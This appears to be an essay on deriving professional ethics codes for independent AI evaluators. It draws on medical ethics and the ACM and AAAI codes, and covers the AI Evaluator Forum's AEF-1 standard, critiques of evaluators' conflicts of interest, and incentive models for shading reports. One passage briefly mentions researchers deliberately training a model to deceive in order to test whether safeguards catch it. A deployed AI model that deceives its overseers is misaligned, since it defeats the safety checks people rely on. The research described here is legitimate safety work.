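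A purpose clause outlasts the founders and can protect staff when a funder wants something else. But it binds individual evaluators only indirectly, through the organisation and its directors. Readers of a misleading report usually cannot enforce the clause. Under the Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, usually at least 2% of the shares, can sue over the balancing duty. Purpose clauses also tend to be broad. A charity set up to "reduce risks from AI" could argue that a softened report served its purpose by preserving access to the next model. A clause that named accurate findings as the purpose would make that argument much harder.

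Each of the three methods suits a different problem. A preamble can settle what the word means, an oath makes a particular person answerable, and a charter constrains the managers who decide which contracts to accept. None of them shows that the chosen goal was the right one, a question philosophers of medicine have argued about for decades.

### The internal morality of medicine

The *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* devoted much of an issue in 2001 to whether medicine has a morality of its own. Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher, argued that it does in *The Internal Morality of Clinical Medicine*. He began with the meeting between a sick person and a doctor. Illness makes the patient vulnerable and dependent. The doctor "professes", or publicly promises, to have the necessary skill and to use it for the patient. They must then reach a decision that is technically right and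 good for this particular patient. Pellegrino held that healing is the purpose of the encounter and that the doctor's duties follow from it. Because this purpose comes from the nature of illness and healing, a medical society cannot vote to change it.

Robert Veatch replied with *The Impossibility of a Morality Internal to Medicine*. He imagined a society that relied on surgeons to castrate singers for an important religious role. The surgeons would be using medical skill for something their society valued, and reflecting on surgery alone would not show whether they should operate. Veatch argued that medicine's many roles have different ends, and that the ends of even a single role can conflict, such as prolonging life and relieving suffering. His most important argument was that the ends of any practice must come from outside it, from some view of what human life is for.

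Tom Beauchamp, in *Internal and External Standards for Medical Morality*, argued that professions can have their own standards, but that these must be justified by a common morality that doctors share with everyone else. Medicine's history gives his argument some force, since doctors once commonly hid fatal diagnoses from patients and considered this good practice. If a profession's own standards were the final test, it is hard to see how patients could have shown that the doctors were wrong.

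Franklin Miller and Howard Brody tried to keep the idea that medicine has an internal morality without claiming that medicine has a fixed essence. In *The Internal Morality of Medicine: An Evolutionary Perspective*, they described medicine's goals and duties as products of history that change along with medicine and the society around it. In their work, the internal duties include competence, honesty about what medicine can do, avoiding harm out of proportion to the benefit, and loyalty to the patient. They and Pellegrino both appealed to the goals of medicine, but they disagreed about what doctors may do. Pellegrino believed that a doctor who helps a patient to die betrays medicine, while Miller and Brody had argued in 1995 that this could be compatible with a doctor's integrity as a last resort.

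That disagreement suggests that a rich goal like healing does not settle hard cases, because people build their answers into their account of the goal. A code that made "safety" the constitutive aim of evaluation would probably have the same problem, since evaluators already disagree about which harms matter most. "Finding out what the system does" is a thinner aim, and it survives Veatch's objections better. Evaluators also have many roles, but a compliance auditor and a tester of hacking abilities both need correct findings. The thin aim cannot resolve a conflict between publishing a finding and preventing its misuse, and Veatch seems right that evaluators need an outside standard for that. He also seems right that society's reasons for wanting correct findings come from outside the practice, which a code can admit with little loss.

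### A code as an agreement among members

The philosopher Michael Davis gave professional duties a different basis in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991). On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, Robert Lund, the head of engineering at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, at first opposed the launch. His superior urged him to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and Lund changed his recommendation. Davis asked what was wrong with that, since Lund was also a manager.

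Davis argued that a code of ethics is a convention among the members of a profession. Each engineer would like to refuse dangerous work, but an engineer who refuses alone may lose the job to someone more compliant. If engineers generally keep to the code, a refusal carries more weight because the employer can expect the next engineer to refuse too. Every member benefits from the others' restraint, so a member who takes that benefit while breaking the rules treats the others unfairly. By Davis's definition, a profession must also openly serve a moral ideal by morally permissible means, and go beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality require.

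The account fits the bargaining between evaluators and developers well. If an evaluator rejects a four-day testing window, a competitor may accept it. If most evaluators had agreed to decline tests that were too short for their stated purpose, a developer would have less to gain from looking for another evaluator. The agreement could also set details that can't be derived from the nature of evaluation, such as whether the normal minimum is 15 or 20 business days.

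Davis and Pellegrino disagree about whether special professional duties exist before anyone has adopted a code. On Davis's view, people in an occupation without such an agreement have no such duties, although ordinary morality still forbids them to lie. Most AI evaluators today would be in that position. A follower of Pellegrino would hold that the duties already exist and that a code merely writes them down. The dispute hardly matters for the ban on rigged results, since a rigged report deceives its readers, which is wrong on either view. It matters much more for rules on minimum time or on accepting free computing power. Those rules are plausible, but an evaluator who has never agreed to them, and whose competitors ignore them, can fairly object to being the only one held to them. The fairness argument also covers only members of the agreement, so what evaluators owe to people harmed by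 an AI system, who never joined it, needs a separate basis.

### Why not do something slightly different?

In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) raised a general difficulty for arguments from constitutive aims. He was responding to philosophers who derive morality from what it is to be an agent, someone who acts for reasons. Even if every agent must have a certain aim, someone could accept this and be content to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim. Telling the shmagent that it is not an agent gives it no reason to change. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch adds that constitutive norms may be as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have, and that they matter to someone only if that person has an independent reason to take part in the activity.

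Some philosophers defend the original arguments by holding that the question is idle because nobody can avoid being an agent. Silverstein also defends them in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), arguing that people have overestimated the objection's force because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

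The appeal to inescapability does not help with professions, because a firm can stop evaluating even if people cannot stop being agents. The firm could instead offer "shmevaluation", which uses the same questions and charts but aims to reassure the client's customers. If an evaluator objected that this was not evaluation, the firm could agree and ask why it should care. Enoch's objection is therefore stronger against a code of ethics than against the theories he had in mind.

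The best reply is that the firm's duties depend on what it tells other people. A firm that openly sells reassurance, under a name nobody confuses with evaluation, has broken no duty of an evaluator. But the name "independent evaluation" is valuable because readers, who cannot repeat the tests themselves, take it to mean that somebody tried to find out the truth, and act on it. A firm that uses the name without having that aim invites readers to rely on something false. If its staff have also signed a code, they have broken a promise. Privately deciding that it was doing something other than evaluation does not excuse the firm, just as a person who says "I promise" is still bound if they privately meant something else.

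This reply concedes a good deal to Enoch. The duty gets its authority from ordinary rules against deceiving people and breaking promises, which come from outside the practice. The constitutive aim supplies only the duty's content, by settling what readers may expect from the word "evaluation". The duty is also conditional, because a firm can avoid it by giving up the name and the promise. And it depends on the name having a reasonably settled meaning. When companies use "evaluation" for everything from a month of adversarial testing to an afternoon with a public benchmark, readers' expectations are weak, and a firm can exploit the vagueness without saying anything clearly false. A published definition would make such deception easier to identify.

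The reply also leaves open whether anyone must commission or perform a genuine evaluation. A developer could commission honestly labelled shmevaluations and release its model based on them. Readers could not complain of a broken promise, though they might have good reason not to use the model. Only a law or the developer's own commitment could require a genuine evaluation. Illinois' SB 315 is such a law, and a developer subject to it cannot meet its audit requirement by renaming the service.

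## How a duty is derived from a value

An evaluator can accept that the work aims at correct findings and still not know whether to take a bonus, agree to a short deadline or publish the test questions. The clauses in a code of ethics settle such matters. Deriving a clause from a value takes several steps, and people who share the value can disagree at any of the later steps.

### Six steps

1. State the value. The drafters say which good the clause should protect, such as accurate public knowledge of what AI systems do. This is a moral claim, and no experiment could establish it.
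2. Name a way the value fails in this line of work. For example, a company might pay for the answer it wants. This is an empirical claim and may be false.
3. Claim that a rule would make the failure rarer. This is also empirical. It is often the least certain step, because it predicts how people will behave once the rule exists, including how they will try to get round it.
4. Choose a duty-bearer. Whether a person or organisation is able to comply is an empirical question, but whether it is fair to put the burden on them is a moral one.
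5. Weigh the cost to other values. The size of the cost is empirical. How much of one good to give up for another is moral.
6. Word the clause. The drafters say who must do what, when and to whom. Each exception they write repeats a moral judgement from step 5, and each definition relies on an empirical guess about which cases will come up.

Deriving a clause requires both a value and a factual belief. For example, "accurate public knowledge is good" supports a ban on bonuses only if one also believes that bonuses distort findings. Someone who holds the same value but thinks bonuses make evaluators search harder could reject the ban. Likewise, proof that bonuses distort findings is a reason to ban them only if distortion matters.

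Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, discusses the gap between theory and practice. Principles such as the one against inflicting harm seem to need supplementing with model cases, empirical data and the experience of organisations, and he thinks it is hard to say precisely how these should be used.

Drafters sometimes write as if duties followed from general principles without further premises. While ACM was revising its code in 2017, some commenters asked for principles on artificial intelligence. The task force declined, explaining in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, that duties about particular technologies were "derivable from the general principles". It gave the example of clause 2.5, on thorough evaluation, which it took to imply that people working in AI should analyse the possible effects of self-changing code in advance. But this needs a further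 premise, that such code may have effects its developers would otherwise miss. The premise is plausible, and most safety researchers would grant it. Even so, the derivation doesn't settle who should do the analysis, how long before release they should do it, or who should see it.

### Specification

In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson gave an influential account of how general norms become usable. Specification makes a general norm more definite by adding who must do what, when and to whom. Furlan lists Richardson's three conditions in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. First, whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the broader one, when both are read as having no exceptions. Second, the narrower norm must add substantive detail, such as where, how or by whom the act is to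 be done. Third, the additions must be relevant to the original norm.

Furlan's medical example starts from respect for patients' autonomy. A specified version requires doctors to follow the instructions that patients left, while competent, for a time when they could no longer decide. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement on research with human subjects, similarly derives informed consent from respect for persons. In evaluation, "tell readers which planned tests you dropped" could become "the lead evaluator lists every dropped test, with the reason, in the published report", so that anyone who follows the second rule also follows the first.

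Specification can also remove some conflicts between norms. When a patient refuses a treatment that would help, respect for autonomy and concern for the patient's welfare seem to clash. The clash may disappear once the first norm covers only competent refusals and the second depends on how large and certain the benefit is.

The ban on payment that depends on findings doesn't fit Richardson's first condition if the broader norm is "report truthfully". An evaluator on a flat fee can still lie, so obeying the ban does not ensure that the norm is satisfied. The ban is a safeguard, linked to truthful reporting by cause and effect. It could count as a specification of "avoid interests that may distort your judgement", but drafters would adopt that norm only because they already believed steps 2 and 3. Listing dropped tests is a way of being open about them whatever its effects, but a safeguard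 has no point if it doesn't work, so a clause that imposes one needs evidence that it does.

### One value, incompatible rules

Valuing accurate public knowledge gives evaluators a reason to publish their test questions, because outsiders can then check whether the questions measure what the report claims. It also gives them a reason to keep the questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train its next model on them. The value therefore supports two rules that evaluators cannot follow for the same questions at the same time, and it does not settle which to adopt. The choice depends on facts, such as how often questions leak into training data, and on how much weight outside checking deserves.

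ACM's clause 2.8, on access to other people's computers, became less strict between the second draft and the final code. The second draft, which ACM (2017) published side by side with other drafts, said that the clause derived from the principle of avoiding harm and that no one should access another's system without permission. The final code, ACM (2018), allows access without permission if the person has a compelling belief that it is consistent with the public good. In a fictional case printed with the code, a web host shelters criminals and ignores every complaint, and a response team writes a worm to destroy the criminals' services. According to the commentary, this is consistent with the code if the team limits the damage to others. The principle of avoiding harm supports both versions of the clause, because break-ins do damage and so do the criminals.

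In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) argue that codes fail to guide software engineers mainly because of underdetermination, meaning that the values in a code don't settle what to do. They cite a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, 73 of which named transparency, and point out that documents that agree on such words still differ widely in what they recommend. When a design can't serve one value better without serving another worse, the engineer has to decide how much weight to give each. Tracking people's movements, for example, might be acceptable in an app for catching athletes who dope but appalling in one for drivers who only want directions. A list of values doesn't settle such choices, so the engineer can pick whichever value supports a decision already made, which Gogoll and colleagues call cherry-picking. They recommend that development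 teams deliberate about each case instead.

Their argument is strong against codes that only list values. It is weaker against a code whose drafters have completed the later steps, because a ban on pay that depends on findings gives an evaluator a clear answer in most cases, whatever other values the code lists. But the drafters still had to choose that rule over its rivals, and Furlan argues that specification does not tell them how to choose. A principle can be specified in many ways, and he thinks supporters of the method have not shown how to compare them. He also quotes Robert Veatch's remark that specifying seems to assume a ranking of principles within the domain. In the six steps, drafters do that ranking at step 5, and they are more honest if they admit it.

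Furlan also raises the deeper objection that no finite set of rules can capture what morality requires. However carefully people write a code, following it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. This is convincing for "be fair" and less so for a clause about the terms of a contract, though the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's point that all rules have vague edges applies there too. For example, it may be unclear whether continued access to a developer's models is a "reward". The ACM task force deliberately accepted some vagueness. It turned down requests to define "harm" and "public good" more specifically, because social values change and because professionals should keep up the skill of thinking about such terms. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, holds that such judgement need not be arbitrary if it stays within the demands of the principles.

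A code can perhaps leave little of this thinking to its readers. For *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed eleven people who develop, market or sell AI agents, and gave them three dilemmas about agents used in manufacturing. The researchers had expected them to reason from twelve values familiar from earlier work, such as fairness and privacy. Most very rarely did, and many turned to the law, company policy or business practice. The sample is tiny and the participants were not evaluators, but the finding is still a reason for a code to state the duty as well as the value.

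### Two tests for a clause

A drafter can check a derivation by deleting the value and asking whether the clause still has support. If it does, either the clause rests on something else or the value adds nothing. The ACM and AAAI codes have nearly identical privacy clauses, but they differ on the use of personal information. ACM tells professionals to use it only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, while AAAI tells them to use it in accordance with the applicable laws and regulations. Without the value of privacy, ACM's sentence would lose much of its support, but AAAI's would keep nearly all of it because AAAI already tells members to obey the law in another clause. In a country with weak privacy laws, AAAI's sentence therefore adds little protection.

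The other test is to change the facts and ask whether the clause should change too. If evaluators could make test questions that were useless for training, the case for secrecy would weaken, and drafters should reconsider a clause that requires it. If they would keep a clause whatever the facts were, it must rest on a moral principle or on habit, and they should be able to say which.

Both tests need care. Several values may support one clause, so it can still be well founded if one of them is dropped. A change in the facts gives the body that issued the code a reason to revise it, but does not by itself give an individual evaluator a reason to ignore it. If evaluators reconsidered every clause whenever circumstances seemed new to them, readers could no longer rely on anyone having followed the code.

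### The ban on payment that depends on findings

The AI Evaluator Forum included this ban in its open letter of 18 September 2026, which said that embedded evaluation organisations should not accept "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". The six steps provide an argument for the ban, which the letter does not give.

The value is accurate public knowledge. The fear is that an evaluator who earns more from a favourable result will lean towards one, perhaps without noticing, by choosing easier tests or ending the search for problems early. The nearest evidence comes from financial auditors, so the concern is plausible but rests on an analogy.

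Step 3 claims that the ban would help. Let $B$ be the bonus for a favourable finding and $V$ the value of the future work that the evaluator expects to get only if the finding is favourable. If leaning raises the chance of a favourable finding by $d$, then the expected gain from leaning is

$$G = d\,(B + V).$$

The ban sets the bonus, $B$, to zero but does not change $V$, the value of future work. Suppose the bonus is $20,000, the future work is worth $200,000, and leaning raises the chance of a good result by ten percentage points. Leaning is then worth $22,000 without the ban and $20,000 with it. A developer could even respond to the ban by hinting at more future work. The ban therefore does little by itself where evaluators depend on repeat business, and a code that relied on it alone would give false comfort. It is still worth having because it is easy to follow and easy to check, since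 a bonus, unlike a hope of future work, usually appears in a contract.

At step 4, the duty clearly falls on the evaluator, because it knows the contract's terms and can refuse to sign. The developer could also choose not to offer those terms, but a code for evaluators can't require it to. It would be unfair to hold individual employees responsible for a contract they may never see, but they can turn down a personal bonus tied to a result.

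The main drawback, at step 5, is that a flat fee doesn't reward effort. Software companies often pay outsiders a bounty for each security flaw they report, which gives people a reason to look hard. Because bounties depend on findings, a ban worded as broadly as the Forum's would rule them out for embedded evaluators. Bounties also encourage people to report many trivial flaws as serious ones, but such exaggeration is easier to catch than a careless "we found nothing". This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of payment differently, at least for evaluators who work from outside the company.

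The drafters might therefore write: "An evaluator shall not request or accept any payment or other reward whose award, size or timing depends on what an evaluation finds. An evaluator may accept a published bounty for a flaw that others can reproduce, if the report discloses it." The Forum's version serves the same value and is simpler and harder to abuse, but it has no exception and so forbids these bounties.

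The ban depends on the value it is derived from. If nobody relied on evaluators for the truth, a fee for a favourable result would be an ordinary commission, like an estate agent's, and there would be little reason to forbid it. The case for the ban also changes with the facts, as it should. If any reader could easily rerun a whole evaluation, readers would notice biased results and the ban could be looser. If studies found that evaluators on flat fees missed many more dangers than those paid bounties, the exception for bounties should be wider.

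### The Forum's five conditions

The payment ban is part of the letter's first condition. The letter lists five conditions without linking each one to a value, so readers have to infer most of the reasoning.

| Condition in the letter | Value at stake | Failure it guards against | Who has to act | What a code could ask of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Accurate findings; trust | Ownership, other business or findings-based pay sways the report | Developers, in choosing evaluators; evaluators, in what they accept and disclose | Refuse such pay; disclose ties |
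| Several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints | Accurate findings across many kinds of harm | One team's blind spots pass unnoticed | Developers | Report where evaluators disagreed |
| Openness about methods, findings, access and terms | Public knowledge, weighed against secrets, privacy and safety | Secrecy terms bury a finding or hide how limited the access was | Evaluators; developers, by limiting secrecy agreements and redactions | Publish the terms; refuse open-ended redaction |
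| Protection from retaliation | Accurate findings | Fear of a lawsuit or lost funding softens the report | Developers; funders | Decline to replace a colleague removed for an unwelcome finding |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged staff | Accurate findings; public safety, weighed against customers' data | Evaluators miss dangers that insiders could see | Developers | State what the team could not reach |

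All five conditions call for action by developers, and the letter addresses evaluators' own conduct mainly in the first and third. This follows from step 4. Only the developer can open its systems to an evaluator or promise not to sue, so a duty placed on anyone else would be useless. But developers are not members of the evaluators' profession, and no professional body could expel them. The letter is not binding. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, and the Forum wants conditions like these to be codified and enforced, with its own AEF-1 standard as one example.

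A code for evaluators can still use the conditions by turning each demand on a developer into a duty to refuse or to disclose, as in the last column. For example, an evaluator can't give itself access to the training data, but it can say in the report that it never saw the data. However, disclosure doesn't improve poor access, and refusal may leave the model with no outside evaluation. The demand belongs in a contract or a law, where someone can enforce it against the company.

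The letter also balances its demands against other interests. It accepts redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Its demand for access makes an exception for data that belongs to customers and other third parties. But the letter asks for very deep access and puts no duty on evaluators to guard what they learn, beyond letting the company seek redactions before publication. A code would have to add such a duty, because the developer's legitimate secrets also need protection.

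### A community code that opens with values

AI Safety South Africa, a network for people who want to work on AI safety, starts its code of conduct with three values. "Holding Complexity" covers humility and independent thought, "Good Vibes" covers warmth and good faith, and "Agency" covers taking action and owning the results. Members should aim to embody all three. The rules come after the values and apply to anyone who takes part in the group's events or online spaces, with penalties that range from a private conversation to a permanent ban. The code covers conduct within the community and does not regulate how anyone tests a model.

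Some of the rules draw on the named values. By default, participants may repeat what others said but not who said it. The value of independent thought supports this rule if people speak more freely when they won't be quoted by name, an empirical claim that is probably true. The rules about listening actively and explaining jargon fit both humility and warmth.

The bans on stalking, threats and unwanted sexual contact rest on people's safety and their right to decide who touches them, so they would be just as justified if the group had never mentioned good vibes. The code mentions safety and fairness in its section on standards but doesn't list them among its values. "Agency" supports hardly any of the rules, though the idea of taking ownership might partly support the advice to report a concern when in doubt.

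The clause most instructive for evaluators requires members to avoid conflicts of interest, or activities, that could compromise the organisation's reputation or effectiveness. An evaluators' code would forbid some of the same conduct, but to protect the accuracy of findings. The difference matters when a conflict is secret, because it is then most dangerous to readers but may not damage anyone's reputation.

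According to its text, the code draws on those of several effective altruism groups, so its drafters probably did not derive every rule from the three values. The values have also changed faster than one would expect the rules to. On 5 September 2026 the Cape Institute for Safe AI, a nonprofit whose staff support the network, issued a code that covers both organisations, and its first two values are curiosity and compassion. Nobody would think that this change made harassment more or less acceptable. The values aren't the reasons for most of the rules, but that doesn't make the rules bad, and values at the top of a code can serve other purposes, such as showing newcomers what sort of group they are joining.

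### Copied clauses and later reasons

A sceptic could say that drafters of professional codes copy clauses from an older code, add a value that sounds right, and call the result a derivation. AAAI's code is a fair test case because it is openly adapted from ACM's. In many clauses, the main change is from "computing professional" to "AI professional". If deriving a clause means starting from the ways AI work goes wrong, there is little sign that AAAI did so.

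ACM's drafters were guided by more than values. When the revision began, Communications of the ACM reported that one of their aims was to express the profession's consensus. They narrowed a clause against discrimination to cover only unfair discrimination, then restored the 1992 wording after critics saw a loophole. Their second draft described the profession's responsibilities as "derived from broadly accepted ethical principles". The third draft dropped this sentence and the one that derived clause 2.8 from avoiding harm, and the drafters gave no reason for either cut in their notes. In the same draft, they added a sentence requiring those responsible for systems that intentionally cause harm to make sure the harm is ethically justified. According to a footnote, they added it to make clear that the code does not prohibit work in the defence industry.

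The sceptic is largely right about how clauses come about, but the clauses can still have good reasons behind them, because a justification found later can be as sound as one that came first. AAAI kept the sentence about intentional harm almost unchanged. It now allows safety researchers to deliberately train a model to deceive, so that they can see whether a safeguard catches it, if the harm is justified and they keep it to a minimum. That is a good reason to have the sentence in a code for AI professionals, even though the original drafters were thinking about weapons. Agreement can also be a reason for a clause, at least when the clause settles on one workable arrangement among several.

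It is easy to invent reasons for a clause after it has been written. If a code lists enough values, one of them will seem to support almost any clause, which Gogoll and colleagues criticize as cherry-picking. A later justification is credible only if it could have failed. One check is to try to defend the opposite clause from the same value. If that is just as easy, the value supports neither clause, and the choice between them must rest on the facts or on weighing their disadvantages.

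Some of the clauses AAAI copied from ACM meet this standard better than others. Clause 2.5, on thorough evaluation, meets it very well. The clause would lose most of its support if nobody cared about safety or accurate knowledge, its opposite is hard to defend, and AI systems are less predictable than most of the software ACM had in mind. The permission in clause 2.8 to break into malicious systems seems weaker, because the safety of a break-in depends on how closely the professional can control it. The 2026 attacks on real websites make it doubtful that an evaluator using AI agents to break in could limit the damage as the clause requires.

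ACM (2018) said that its finished code translates broad principles into concrete statements about conduct, but the code leaves out the drafters' notes that were footnoted in earlier drafts. An evaluators' association could print beside each clause the failure it is meant to prevent and the evidence for it. Members could then tell when the facts behind a clause had changed, and another body copying the clause could check whether the reason for it applied to its own work.

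## Clauses on independence and conflicts of interest

Independence clauses exist because an evaluator's other interests can make a report differ from what the tests found. A conflict of interest is an interest that could reasonably be expected to distort a professional's judgement, whether or not it does. Evaluators accused of a conflict usually reply that their findings were honest. This may well be true, but the conflict remains because readers who cannot repeat the tests have no way of knowing.

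A clause can forbid a conflict of interest, require the evaluator to disclose it, or keep the conflicted person out of the decision. Bans are the most reliable, but they exclude many experts, since most have some tie to the AI companies. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, bans control by the developer and relies on disclosure for many other ties.

### What AEF-1 asks for

Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for their own work. Its first author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Charles Foster, who works on policy at METR, and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the other authors. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed. The authors therefore knew the work well, but they also had a reason to prefer conditions their own organisations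 could meet.

The standard runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for each evaluation. Bak-Coleman quotes its main provisions on independence. Section 2.2 rules out organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the "system provider", meaning the developer. Section 2.4, on disclosure, begins with a general condition: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." It then covers any equity that the developer's competitors hold in the evaluator, and any staff on the evaluation who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. The standard also covers shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant.

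The ban in section 2.2 depends on what counts as financial control, but its wording gives no threshold. A developer that supplies 5% of an evaluator's income probably has little control over the evaluator, while one that supplies 80% probably has a lot, even if nobody mentions the money. The Forum's 2026 open letter is more explicit in banning pay that depends on findings.

AEF-1 also covers access, because an evaluator that can run only the tests a developer permits is not independent, even if it has no financial conflict of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises these conditions. The evaluator needs at least the ability to ask the model whatever it likes, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation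 of the results.

These conditions apply to an evaluator that is already in a position to test a model. Adan and colleagues ask who can reach that position, using a study of twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Some teams designed their own evaluations but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access they needed, and these teams had at most partial independence. Such a team might be unable to repeat its test when the next model comes out, even if it has no conflict of interest to disclose.

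METR completed the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026 and again for its assessment of Anthropic, published in November. The AI Evaluator Forum also cites SecureBio's published principles and a mental health evaluation by Transluce as early adoption. According to Dave and colleagues, the Forum's eight founding members include the research organisation RAND and a Princeton University project, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. But most of these adopters are organisations that wrote the standard, and evaluators fill in the checklist about themselves.

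### Bak-Coleman's objections

On 28 November 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman published a critique of the Forum's members and their funders. People involved in the project then referred him to AEF-1, which he critiqued on 3 December. The Forum does not appear to have answered the second critique publicly.

Bak-Coleman starts with an invented case in which a man helps to found an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation. Their father, who is also an investor in the company, funds the organisation through his charity. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with new shares. He also worries that an unfavourable report would mean no further invitations. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

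He seems to be right about the questions, but the general condition in section 2.4 is wider than they are. A job offer from the company under test is a potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation, so an evaluator who didn't disclose it would not meet the condition, even after answering every specific question truthfully. The weakness is that a general norm leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant, and people who fill in forms tend to answer only what the form asks.

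The gap is clearest for recent and future employment. The checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", which leaves out someone who resigned last month or starts next month. Scientific journals routinely look back further, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One person left OpenAI, later joined METR, and was credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. Another had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of an OpenAI model. The third took part in METR's assessment of Anthropic while discussing a job there, and the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

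That assessment came out shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so investors had reason to read it. But Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR disclosed more than the question required, so readers could judge the tie, though anyone who looked only at the checklist would have missed it. None of the three examples shows that a tie changed a finding.

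A code could close this gap by covering ties from, say, the two years before an evaluation and requiring evaluators to report job talks when they begin. A complete ban on people with recent ties would exclude former employees, who often know best where a developer's tests are weak. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a compromise for their medical guideline panels, where a member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could explain how the company trains its models and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

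One objection to AEF-1 is that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by competitors of the developer under test, but does not expressly bar those competitors from controlling them. Section 2.2 counts only the developer under test as the provider, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching it. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The loophole exists either way, and adding competitors to section 2.2 would easily close it. A rival's influence could also make a report too harsh, which rules written to prevent overly favorable reports can miss.

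The objection about family and friends is also right as far as the specific questions go. A sister's shares can matter as much as a husband's, and a check on shares alone would overlook a spouse's job or seat on a board. However, a rule that listed every cousin and former housemate would be intrusive and hard to follow in such a small field. METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes with approval, instead has staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether publishing them would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". This test covers siblings, friends and anything else the drafters forgot. But insiders have to guess what an outsider would think, so someone outside the organisation should probably apply the test in serious cases.

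Donors' investments are the hardest of these ties to deal with. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and Bak-Coleman doubts that routing the money through a nonprofit removes the influence. He asks how readers would feel about a body called "Cleaner Futures" that judged oil companies with money from oil investors. The comparison is fair as a point about trust, but it is less clear which way such a donor would push an evaluator, because many of these donors give money out of fear of what AI may do. An evaluator may also know nothing about a donor's investments. A code could require evaluators to ask any donor who supplies more than a tenth of their budget about large holdings in AI developers, and to publish the answer or the refusal to give one.

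His remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited back. He is right, and redrafting the standard would not fix this, because it describes an evaluation that has already happened, and the developer decides later whether to invite the evaluator again.

### What a favourable report is worth

The earlier calculation for the ban on contingent pay treated the value of future work as a single sum. Splitting that sum into its parts shows which rules would reduce it. All the numbers here are invented.

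Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem and can either report it plainly or shade the report, meaning make it more favourable than the evidence supports. The next engagement is worth $W$ = $1 million. The developer renews with probability $p_F$ = 0.9 after a favourable report and $p_C$ = 0.5 after a critical one. Let $B$ be any bonus for a favourable report, $q$ the chance that somebody exposes the shading, and $L$ the evaluator's loss if they do. The expected gain from shading is

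$$G = B + (p_F - p_C)\,W - qL.$$

With no bonus and no chance of exposure, shading is worth (0.9 − 0.5) × $1 million, or $0.4 million. The evaluator can learn that shading pays without any threat from the developer, by noticing which of its competitors get rehired.

| Arrangement | Renewal after favourable report | Renewal after critical report | Gain from shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of $0.1 million for a favourable report | 0.9 | 0.5 | $0.5 million |
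| Ban on contingent pay | 0.9 | 0.5 | $0.4 million |
| Ban and disclosure, with a 10% chance of exposure and a $2 million loss | 0.9 | 0.5 | $0.2 million |
| Pooled fund, but the developer picks the evaluator | 0.9 | 0.5 | $0.4 million |
| Pooled fund, and an outside body assigns the evaluator | 0.6 | 0.6 | $0 |
| The same, but the developer can turn an evaluator away | 0.6 | 0.5 | $0.1 million |

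Like the ban, disclosure doesn't change the chance of renewal, so it helps only if it leads readers to check the report more closely, which raises the chance of exposure. With these numbers, the chance of exposure would have to reach 20% to make shading pointless. It may be much lower for reassuring reports, which are the hardest to check.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The effect may be smaller among professional evaluators, who have reputations to protect, unlike the advisers in the experiment.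 The result is still a reason not to assume that completing a disclosure checklist removes the bias.

In this model, pooling the money does nothing to reduce an evaluator's incentive to favor the developer if the developer still chooses the evaluator. Assigning evaluators removes that incentive because their chance of further work no longer depends on what they report. Some of the incentive returns if the developer can refuse an evaluator or controls access.

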